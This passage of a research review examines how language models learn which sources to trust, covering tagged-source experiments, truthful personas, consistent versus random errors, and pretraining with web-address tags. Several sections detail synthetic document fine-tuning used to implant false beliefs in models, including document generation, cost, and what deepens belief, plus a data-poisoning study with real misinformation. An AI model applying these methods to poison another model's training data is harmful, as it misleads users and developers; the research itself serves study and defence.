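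Word order made a large difference. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the effect appeared only if the definition ended with the name, as in "hvtkpo xyz Cleopatra". If the alias came after the name, the model performed very poorly and the tags made no difference. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact stated in one direction often can't give it in the other. Tags can't improve an association that the model never learns, so in real text their benefit may depend on how a fact happens to be phrased.

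The effect weakened with larger batches, where the model processed more documents before each update to its parameters. It almost disappeared when a batch held nearly the whole dataset.

The researchers reproduced the effect with questions about books and films, with Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, and with an image-recognition network in which a pattern of pixels served as the tag. The evidence from T5, a model with a different architecture, is much less clear. They also trained a very small model from scratch on a puzzle about sets of numbers, where the effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. When they gave that model more questions about each alias, its accuracy could reach 99%, but correct definitions stopped making any difference. A model learns that a source is reliable only while the source's information still helps it answer questions.

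In the main experiment, every reliable definition in the first stage came with five answers that confirmed it, and the model went through them 20 times. Few claims on the web are checked nearly as much. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy datasets, and a later search for a credibility effect in realistic documents found none.

### Two explanations

The explanation with the most support concerns gradients. The gradient of a document records how the loss on that document would change with each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters against it. Let $g_D$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_Q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias with its answer. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ to learn the definition, its loss on the answer changes by approximately

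$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta \, (g_D \cdot g_Q)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. When they are at right angles, the model can learn to reproduce the definition perfectly without its answers improving. This would explain why a model predicts both kinds of definition equally well but uses one kind more.

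Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes the parameters so that the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align better with those of their answers. Aligning the false definitions in the same way would have made the model worse at predicting its training data. To test this, they took a model trained only on the first stage and computed gradients for the second stage's aliases. The cosine similarity between the gradients of definitions and answers was higher for the reliable tag.

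That measurement doesn't explain much, because the formula makes alignment almost equivalent to the effect. The cause of the alignment is still unknown. It could be training on small random batches, which is known to favor parameters where the gradients of different batches agree. This tendency weakens as batches grow, as implicit meta-learning did. But the model's accuracy on every group of aliases also fell as batches grew, so the batch experiments can't show whether this tendency is the cause.

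The other explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two sources slightly differently and learns to look up only those with the reliable tag when it answers a question. New definitions are then stored in the same places as old ones with the same tag.

The researchers tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They used the activity while the model processed a question about an alias to predict which tag had introduced that alias in training. The probe did no better than guessing when definitions had the standard order of tag, alias and name, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag. Since the effect appears in both orders, the model probably doesn't recall the tag and then decide whether to use the definition. A summary of the paper that Krasheninnikov posted in July 2024 describes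 selective retrieval as "wrong / incomplete as stated". A weaker version is still possible, in which the model looks only where it stores definitions with the reliable tag and retrieves noise if the definition isn't there.

If models generally lose track of the tag, they can't discard what they learned from a source that is later discredited, because they have no recoverable record of which claims came from it. A historian who learns that a chronicle was forged, by contrast, can go back through their notes and strike out whatever came from it.

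Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it useful to think of the model as learning what the tags mean, so that one comes to stand for "is" and the other for "is not". But they don't think this view would have predicted the result, because the training data never rewards the model for applying those meanings to new aliases. They also tried definitions with the actual words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags, without a first stage. The model then learned names better from the "is" statements, but it was no better at questions about the person's country and other attributes.

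### Marking the documents worth storing

A web page listing the serial numbers of random products may be accurate but useless, and a model trained on it has less room for anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this effect with biographies of made-up people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, in varying words. The researchers generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored.

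In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They then added junk until it made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most of them appeared once or not at all. Training took eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored as little as a twentieth as much useful knowledge. More training recovered most of the loss, though models that saw each useful fact 1,000 times with junk still stored 1.3 times less of this knowledge than models that saw each one 100 times without it.

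Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and eliminated it at 300 appearances. The model received no instruction that the token marked valuable text. The token plausibly helped because it made it possible to predict whether an unfamiliar name would appear again, which can't be predicted from the name alone.

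Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should add domain names such as wikipedia.org to their pretraining data, because models will learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. The experiment supports a narrower claim. It used one token, which marked all of the useful text and none of the junk, whereas the pages under a real domain name vary widely in value. More importantly, the junk was not false and did not contradict the useful biographies. The model learned which documents contained facts that would recur, but this does not show that it can learn which sources are accurate, because false claims can recur as often as true ones.

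By contrast, when the seven eighths consisted of highly repetitive junk, made up of many variations on the biographies of only 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge as they had without any junk. A web full of copies therefore takes up little of a model's memory. Copies do harm through the weight they carry when they disagree with other text.

### Grouping truthful authors

Unlike the sources in these experiments, real authors carry no tag that marks them as good or bad, and none is right about everything. Models still seem to acquire some general ability to tell true statements from false ones. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that models group authors who resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar style and agree on many facts. A model could represent what they share,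 which the paper calls a truthful persona, and apply it to subjects that one of them has never covered.

They tested the idea with artificial arithmetic. Every operator in their corpus has a true meaning and a false one. If a symbol's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, the correct result for 3 and 2 is 5 and the false result is 1. Each equation begins with the name of its author, or agent. Truthful agents use the true meaning at least 80% of the time and untruthful agents at most 20%.

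The important comparison is between two corpora. In one, agents A and B were truthful about all four operators and agent C about none, so an agent that was truthful about one operator was truthful about all of them. In the other, each of these agents was truthful about only two operators, and the agents' pairs of operators overlapped little. Four more agents, D to G, appeared in both corpora but never used the fourth operator. The researchers then asked the model to complete equations by these agents that used the fourth operator.

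The model trained on the corpus with truthful and untruthful groups predicted that the consistently truthful agent, G, would be right about the fourth operator and that the consistently untruthful one, D, would be wrong. Its predictions for the agents in between were erratic. The model trained on the corpus without groups showed no clear pattern and predicted that even G would be wrong, apparently because the agent most similar to G had been wrong about that operator.

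Fricker insisted that competence varies with the topic, and this experiment shows when a model can safely ignore that variation. Carrying trust from one subject to another works if the people who are right about medicine also tend to be right about history, but it misleads the model if the corpus comes from specialists who are each sound on their own subject and careless about others. Joshi and colleagues assume that truthful agents agree on most things, though they note that in practice such agents don't agree on every fact.

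Using probes, the researchers also found that the model computed both the true and the false answer before giving one. Whichever agent's name opened the equation, the probes could recover the true answer more than 91% of the time and the false answer more than 79%. For the answers to an unrelated operation, the figures were below 48% and about 25%. So the model had computed what each kind of author would write, and the name determined which answer it gave. Because every equation began with a name, the experiment does not show what the model would answer by default.

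Their evidence from a real model is more mixed. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant model from Stanford, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58% of its answers as truthful, up from 32% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the figure to 7%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from practice at answering questions. But many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and a model can score well by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while false fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. These results are stronger evidence that dishonesty spreads from one topic to another than that honesty does.

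### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Each of these models had a tag, a token or an author's name to use besides the claims themselves. Krestnikov's corpora have no such cues. Each mathematics problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing shows where either came from. Because correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent, any preference for the correct ones must come from the form of the errors.

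Researchers usually test for a preference by checking whether the model gives the correct solution more probability than a wrong one. This test is biased toward the correct solution when errors vary. If a problem has four possible wrong answers, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its corpus gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced, on average 12 per problem, and calculated the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure.

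| How the wrong solutions arise | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A different random error each time | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| An error that depends on one visible digit of the problem | not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

The 86-million-parameter models preferred the truth to random errors by only a modest margin, whereas the biased test would have put them at 87%. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, partly because they assigned probability to answers that never occurred. The consistent false rule did about as well as the truth at every size. Its slight lead at 86 million parameters came mostly from its shorter solutions, and when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the correct share was 49.3%.

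A model is more likely to reproduce errors that follow a consistent rule than random ones, because it can calculate them from the problem, as it does correct solutions. It has to memorise each random error separately, and it does so imperfectly. Once the model has learned both the correct rule and the false one, each accounts for half of the solutions it has seen, so the loss is lowest when it splits its probability evenly between them.

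The title of Krestnikov's paper comes from a stronger version of this idea, in which a model prefers whichever system of answers it can describe more briefly. The tests did not support it. Krestnikov made a false rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 and then 64 separate numbers, which should have made the model favor the truth more at each step. Instead, the truth's share was 55.6% with one number and 51.3% with 64. The revised paper withdraws the claim and keeps compression only as the motivation for the experiments. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding, because the model slightly favored the truth even though a false rule with one stored number is consistent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that.

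It does seem to matter whether the model can predict which error will appear. When the wrong answer depended on a single digit of the problem, the correct share fell below 50%. But when Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the wrong one the corpus would have used, models with 474 million parameters still gave the correct solution about 65% of the probability. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers, so the models may have been less sure of the arithmetic rather than more inclined to the error.

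Models showed the same weakness on real text. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing every name consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text assigned the true version of a new paragraph a higher probability in only 46 to 49% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

In these corpora, random errors meet the independence criterion, while errors from a single false rule violate it completely, because anyone who has seen one of them can predict the next. Next-token training therefore gives a model part of the benefit of independent sources. When errors vary, as with forum posters who each make a different mistake, the correct answer can become the most probable one even if the model has no preference for the truth. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems themselves,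 those trained with random errors got 53% right and those trained with a consistent false rule got 36%.

Training doesn't teach a language model the other part of weighing sources, which is discounting those that err together. Historians take a shared mistake as a sign of copying, but a language model can learn it like any other regularity.

The training method is only partly responsible for this, because in Krestnikov's corpus the correct solutions agree with one another as perfectly as the false ones do. A historian who knew no mathematics and had only these texts would see two schools of equal size, each with its own rule, and could not tell which had copied a mistake. To choose between them, the historian would need to know who wrote the solutions and how accurately those writers had answered questions whose answers were already known.

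## Fine-tuning on false documents with credentials or warnings

A large pretrained model has learned something about the reputations of real sources. Its training text includes thousands of pages that mention Oxford University or the US Food and Drug Administration, and it could use that information when a new document attributes a claim to either. The experiments on artificial corpora couldn't test this because their tags were random strings and their authors were invented. Slocum and colleagues trained a capable model on realistic documents that state something false, varying who vouches for the claim and whether the document carries a warning.

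### Writing the false documents

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, begins with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. One such world includes a 2018 discovery that financial traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, supported by brain scans at Stanford and an analysis of 14 million trades. A language model lists the kinds of document that such a world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles, then drafts, critiques and revises individual documents. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per claim.

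The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta that has already been post-trained. Every synthetic document opens with the same short marker, which is excluded from the loss. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false account of the success of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The marker and the web pages make this much rarer, but the model still treats the claim as true when it answers questions that don't include the marker.

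Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one per model, and graded them by how much they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, since the model's training data ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but not general knowledge |
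| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but is wrong on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

The model adopted claims more easily if it had assigned them a fairly high probability before fine-tuning. On most measures, that prior probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success. The egregious claims also needed more documents. This pattern resembles Hume's view that a less likely event requires stronger testimony.

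### Measuring belief depth

Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues test it with indirect tasks, direct challenges and probes of the model's internal activity.

The fine-tuned models did well on the first two, except on some egregious claims. The effects could extend to distantly related questions. For example, training on false gravitational laws changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. One model had learned that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they actually rejected. When the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, it repeated the false result, with the invented 52–48 margin. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, which reasons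 at length before answering, rarely changed sides once it had begun to argue for either version.

Beliefs about egregiously false claims were less consistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage.

For the third test, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. On the fine-tuned model, these probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any single pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. This test identified most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it, because the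 probe may have picked up on words such as "surprising", which the synthetic documents used unusually often.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects that implanted beliefs raise the same doubts as any other belief that researchers attribute to a model. The model might be playing a role, or believe the claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues partly answer the worry about role-play. They instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It often dropped the pretence. Fine-tuned models maintained their implanted claims much more often than the ordinary model did, if the claims were subtle or about events before the cutoff. The gravity example justifies the worry about context.

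A model can also give a false answer almost every time it is asked directly, yet make little use of it in another task. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. Each model then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

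The game's rule can correct a stray wrong answer, which hides some of the influence, but the gap was already visible in single answers. The gap also fits a result from Slocum and colleagues. A model they trained on paraphrases of one description did as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones. The variety of the documents seems to spread a belief into the rest of a model's knowledge.

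Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training that included 100 passages from the false posts, models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Models often repeated the story of the arrests but not the number. The result for the false posts varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers in 12, but it suggests that a model can pick up a false impression without tens of thousands of documents written for the purpose.

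### Changing who vouches for the claim

To test the effect of credentials, Slocum and colleagues had the language model Claude revise the finished synthetic documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible. The first version replaced all the fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. The second used believable invented names, and the third removed affiliations and other marks of credibility. The fourth kept the claim but replaced technical language with everyday language.

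The first three versions produced equally strong beliefs. Lay language weakened belief on some tests, most clearly when the model had to choose the correct description from full accounts of the true world and the false one. Those accounts are highly technical, so they may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain-language documents. The rewriting also tended to make the documents more generic. For both reasons, it is hard to tell whether the model responded to technical language as a sign of authority.

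Other features of the documents mattered much more. In a separate experiment, the researchers started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the description of the false world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Correcting the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect.

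However consistent the 40,000 documents are, a historian applying the independence criterion would count them as a single witness, because they all derive from one description, whatever names appear in them. The signs of a common origin can be obvious. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe using the same method at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic text and had to tell the document-writing model to avoid overused names.

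The credentials experiment might have missed an effect because it used 40,000 documents. False beliefs usually appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for the more plausible claims they are already strong on simple questions by 10,000, so a credential such as a famous university could add little at 40,000. This can't be the whole explanation, because belief could still have risen for egregious claims and on the harder tests. But repeating the experiment with 2,000 documents would be a fairer test of credentials and closer to real text, where few false claims appear in tens of thousands of articles.

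### Adding a warning

An explicit warning might prevent a model from forming a false belief, even if credentials don't strengthen one. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a sentence saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another version attributed the document to "Makebelievistan".

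The warnings weakened belief only in egregious claims and had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model a document with a warning and asked whether to trust it, the model easily recognised the warning and concluded that the document was false. Similarly, the original Llama model rated most of the documents without a warning as highly synthetic, but still learned from them. A model may be able to judge a document but not use that ability during training, or it may recognise during training that the document is false and absorb the claim anyway. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

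An instruction to pretend worked better. The researchers tested this by training on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a message that set out the false story, described it as false and instructed the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the message and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer answered as if the claim were true, whatever the claim's grade.

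| Text added during training | Format | Plausible false claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the content is false | Documents | Little or no change | Belief weaker |
| Warning that the content is false | Conversations | No change | Belief weaker |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | Belief weaker on the hardest test | Belief prevented |
| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | Belief prevented | Belief prevented |

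Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction shifts the model into a role, so that training changes how it behaves in that role and leaves its normal answers alone. The table partly supports this, because warnings in conversations did not work and the instruction to pretend did. But the opening message also contained the false story. A model that can read the claim there can predict much of what follows without changing what it believes elsewhere, so the loss does less to change those beliefs.

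Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, provide some evidence for this second explanation. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag, so they trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each opened with their own false claim in that tag. The tag presented the claim as a fact, with no instruction to pretend. They tested the model with simple questions about claims absent from training. It acted on the tagged claim without citing the prompt on 9% of these questions before training and on 86% after training on 10,000 claims. Under repeated challenge, these beliefs were weaker than those from fine-tuning on the claim itself.

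Their choice of learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, matters more here. At the lowest of three rates, training raised belief only when the claim was in the tag. At twice and four times that rate, the model came to believe the claims without the tag as well. A description at the top of a document can therefore keep a false claim out of a model's default behaviour, but only if the learning rate is low enough. Sutradhar and Roger also mixed in ordinary questions with normal answers and no tag, to keep the model's usual behaviour unchanged. A developer who only labels a page "unreliable" does neither of these things, and the label doesn't state the page's claims in advance.

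### Comparing the results with learned trust

In the two-stage experiment with random tags, a model learned less from new claims by a source that had previously been wrong. Slocum and colleagues cite that experiment as their reason for testing credentials, but they found that credentials had no strong effect. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

The random tags predicted other training data, so a model that had learned which tag to rely on could answer the accompanying questions better. In the synthetic documents, by contrast, nothing else depends on whether an Oxford professor or an invented one makes the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this part of the explanation in their own setting and found that uninformative tags had no effect. An equivalent test with realistic documents would first show the model that some institutions are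 usually right and others usually wrong, a stage Slocum and colleagues did not include, and then attribute new claims to both.

Pretraining might have taught Llama which institutions are reliable, though. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that models in tag experiments infer a source's reliability from how well its information fits the rest of their training data. Llama had plenty of text from which to make that inference about famous universities. If it had done so and used the result when learning from new documents, real institutions should have had an advantage over invented ones. They had none, which is evidence that ordinary pretraining doesn't create much trust of this kind, or at least that names in the body of a document don't activate it. A source tag at the top might work differently.

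The tag and credentials experiments may also conflict less than they seem to. In the tag experiment, the good source did no better than an unfamiliar one on the direct naming test, and the difference arose because the bad source did worse. The credentials experiment compared prestigious names with unfamiliar names and with no names, but it did not include a source with a bad record, such as a newspaper notorious for inventing stories. The tag results suggest that such a source would be the most likely to have an effect, and testing it would require only one more set of revised documents.

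The effect could also be too small to detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged over many runs to measure theirs, while Slocum and colleagues had at most 24 claims, which differed widely in how easily models came to believe them. That variation could hide a difference of a few percentage points. Neither group has tested this by running the credentials experiment on hundreds of claims.

Finally, nothing in the synthetic training data rewarded distrust. When a document opens with a warning and then repeatedly states that cakes bake at 450 °F, predicting "450" lowers the model's loss whether or not the model discounts the claim. No later text penalises it for treating the claim as true. In the tag experiment, by contrast, relying on the unreliable source made the model worse at predicting the answers. The nearest test of this explanation used the words "is" and "is not" as tags, and the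 negation only partly controlled what the model learned. A direct test would train a model on documents with warnings alongside documents that give the correct facts, then check whether it learns to discount new claims that carry warnings.

The lack of any reward for distrust seems the strongest of these explanations for the warnings, because it could hold even if the model understands them. The explanation for credentials is less clear because there is no comparison with a discredited source.

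### Differences from pretraining

All these experiments fine-tune a model that has finished pretraining, and most use one that has also been post-trained. The synthetic documents make up half of the fine-tuning documents, concern a single claim and never disagree. In pretraining, a false claim appears among other text about the same subject while the model is still learning what kinds of sources there are. Labels have more opportunity to become useful there, because the same label can appear on millions of documents whose claims other documents confirm or contradict. The failure of warnings in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that labels would fail in pretraining.

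Training on documents after post-training also has side effects. Højmark and Scheurer found that between 2 and 10% of responses from the open model gpt-oss-120b could trail off into random text, and that scores on general benchmarks fell. They also found that models could recall an implanted fact when asked but ignore it in their reasoning and actions. To make models use such facts, they dropped the opening marker, and sometimes the ordinary web pages, that Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning claims too often.

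The implanted claims are also isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not study values or larger systems of belief. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports fine-tuning Google's Gemini 3 Flash on both similar documents and conversations to give it desirable traits. The conversations effectively instilled the traits, including in situations unlike those in training, so the documents alone can't be credited with the success.

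## Pretraining with web addresses and source descriptions

Tagging pretraining documents with their source goes back to CTRL (2019), a language model trained with a "control code", such as a source domain, in front of each document. Users could steer the output by starting a prompt with one of those codes.

Later researchers studied whether tags also improve a model when the prompt has no tag, mostly using multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about how efficiently a model learns than about which of two conflicting sources it follows.

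### Training with domain names

Gao and colleagues call their method metadata conditioning then cooldown, or MeCo. For the first 90% of training, every document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. This adds almost no overhead, because most web corpora already record each page's URL. They exclude the tag's tokens from the loss because preliminary runs that included them did slightly worse. For the last 10%, they train on new documents without tags, continuing the same learning rate schedule.

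Without that final phase, the model averaged only 50.3 on untagged prompts, well below ordinary training, mostly because of large drops on two of the ten tests. CommonsenseQA fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, fell from 42.7 to 28.8. Mixing the untagged documents in throughout training worked nearly as well as saving them for the end (56.4 against 56.7).

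In the main comparison, the researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. Tags raised the average score from 55.7 to 56.7. A model trained without tags needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the tagged model used a third less data. On two other web corpora, tags raised the score by 1.1 and 0.8 points. The gain was 0.2 points for models with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for those with 3 billion and 8 billion.

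The one-point gain is small and uneven. OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, rose by 5.2 points and TruthfulQA by 3.3, which together make up 85% of the net improvement. Three of the ten scores fell. OpenBookQA scores are also noisy. The ordinary model scored 50.2 less than a third of the way through training and 46.0 at the end.

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of documents, and the average score varied by only about 0.1. This estimate leaves out any variation from the first nine tenths. Replication by another group is stronger evidence for the result. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a different corpus with full web addresses as tags. Over three training runs, the model averaged 47.7 on nine tests, compared with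 46.7 for ordinary training.

Tags did not make the MeCo model better at predicting untagged text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on new documents, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model.

### Putting an address in the prompt

The MeCo model still responds to addresses after its untagged phase. Gao and colleagues tested it on CommonsenseQA questions without worked examples, putting different addresses in front. It scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 with boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the text the model generated freely less toxic.

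Most of the 7.3-point gap between the trivia site and 4chan comes from the trivia site, whose address raised the score by 6.2 points compared with using no address, while 4chan's lowered it by only 1.1. The model may have learned which site to trust, but trivia sites are also full of short questions followed by answers, so the address may simply have led the model to produce that kind of text.

Invented addresses also raised the MeCo model's average, from 56.7 to 57.2, and left the ordinary model's almost unchanged. The researchers made up one address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives first. An invented site has no track record, so the model must have been responding to the words in its name, which any site owner can choose. A fairer test of trust would compare two real trivia sites, one accurate and one often wrong.

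### Scrambled addresses

Gao and colleagues also varied the tag itself, again testing every model without a tag in the prompt.

| Tag during training | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending only | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name, for the commonest 2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
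| Scrambled domain name | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic, written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The most informative result is that scrambled addresses did as well as real ones. Nobody writes about a random string, so a model trained with one in place of the BBC's address can't connect the tag with the many pages that discuss the BBC's reputation. The gain therefore can't depend on linking a site to its reputation. Instead, the tags seem to help by showing which documents belong together. Topic tags did almost as well, which supports this explanation, because a topic has no reputation for accuracy.

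A model could still learn some kinds of trust from scrambled addresses, because each string still identifies its site. The model could learn from a site's own pages how useful they are for predicting other text. Random tags were enough for this in the implicit meta-learning experiments, and so was the special token that marked useful biographies among junk.

Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations without choosing between them. The model may learn to prioritize documents from useful sources, in effect adjusting its own training mix. Or the tags may only help it organize the corpus, without its learning which groups of documents are good. The second explanation is slightly favored by a test that tagged only the most common 2% of sites, each with more than about 100 documents. Part of the gain disappeared, and that part must have come from the less common sites, where the model had few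 documents from which to judge each site's quality. But this is weak evidence, because the difference was only 0.4 points between single runs.

Fan and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model learns which documents are good. They trained small classifiers on their models' internal activity to predict a document's quality, meaning its educational value, which isn't the same as accuracy. The classifiers did best on the models pretrained with web addresses or detailed quality scores, and worst on the ordinary model. Addresses therefore help a model represent quality, but the model may not use that information when it learns, just as Llama could recognise a synthetic document and still absorb its claims.

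To settle the question, researchers would have to plant conflicting claims on good and bad sites during pretraining and then ask the model about them without a tag in the prompt, which neither group did.

### Why tags can hurt on short prompts

Without a tag, a model has to guess the source from the text so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. If $s$ is the source, then

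$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_i \mid s,\, x_{<i})$$

The first factor is the model's guess about which source it is reading, and the second is how that source would continue the text. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the guess and so change the answer. If a tag gives the source $s$, the model doesn't have to guess, which protects it from misleading text in the prompt but also gives it no practice at guessing.

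Higuchi and colleagues used their artificial grammars to show how much that practice can matter. They built each sequence in five steps and chose one of two sets of rules at each step, which makes 32 possible grammars. The tags revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training sequences had no informative tag.

Given five tokens of a new sequence and no tag, the model trained with tags that revealed one choice completed the sequence grammatically 80% of the time, about the same as the model trained without tags. The model trained with three choices revealed did so only 7% of the time, nearly as low as with full tags. This problem went away quickly as prompts grew longer. Given 25 tokens, the models trained with one or three choices revealed completed sequences grammatically 88% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained without tags.

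Probes suggest why the effect of tags depends on prompt length. After five tokens, a classifier could recover the grammar from the internal activity of the model trained without tags, but it did no better than chance on the two models trained with the most detailed tags. Tags help a model learn how each grammar continues, but they also make it harder to learn to infer which grammar is in use. That drawback disappears with a long prompt, which contains enough text to identify the grammar anyway.

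One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Without tags in the prompt, all the models had almost the same prediction loss, even five tokens into a sequence (0.8867 for the model trained without tags and 0.8866 for the one trained with full tags). A model that can't tell which grammar it is reading should make worse predictions. Higuchi and colleagues think the two effects offset each other, but it would be surprising if they cancelled so exactly. A single wrong token makes a whole sequence ungrammatical, so perhaps accuracy collapsed because of errors too rare to show up in the average loss.

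It isn't clear how far this applies to real models. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, which gives the model much more context than the single line people often type. They ran some tests without examples, but only on the tagged model, so those results can't be compared with an ordinary model's. Their final phase of untagged training might also restore the ability to guess. Higuchi and colleagues didn't test this, because they mixed tagged and untagged sequences throughout training.

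### Which tags help, and where to put them

Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of tag, placed before or after the document. They report scores averaged over nine tests, with no informative tag in the prompt.

| Tag | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Educational score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
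| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Tags placed in front of the document helped only when they were detailed. Models trained with web addresses or two-digit scores there needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

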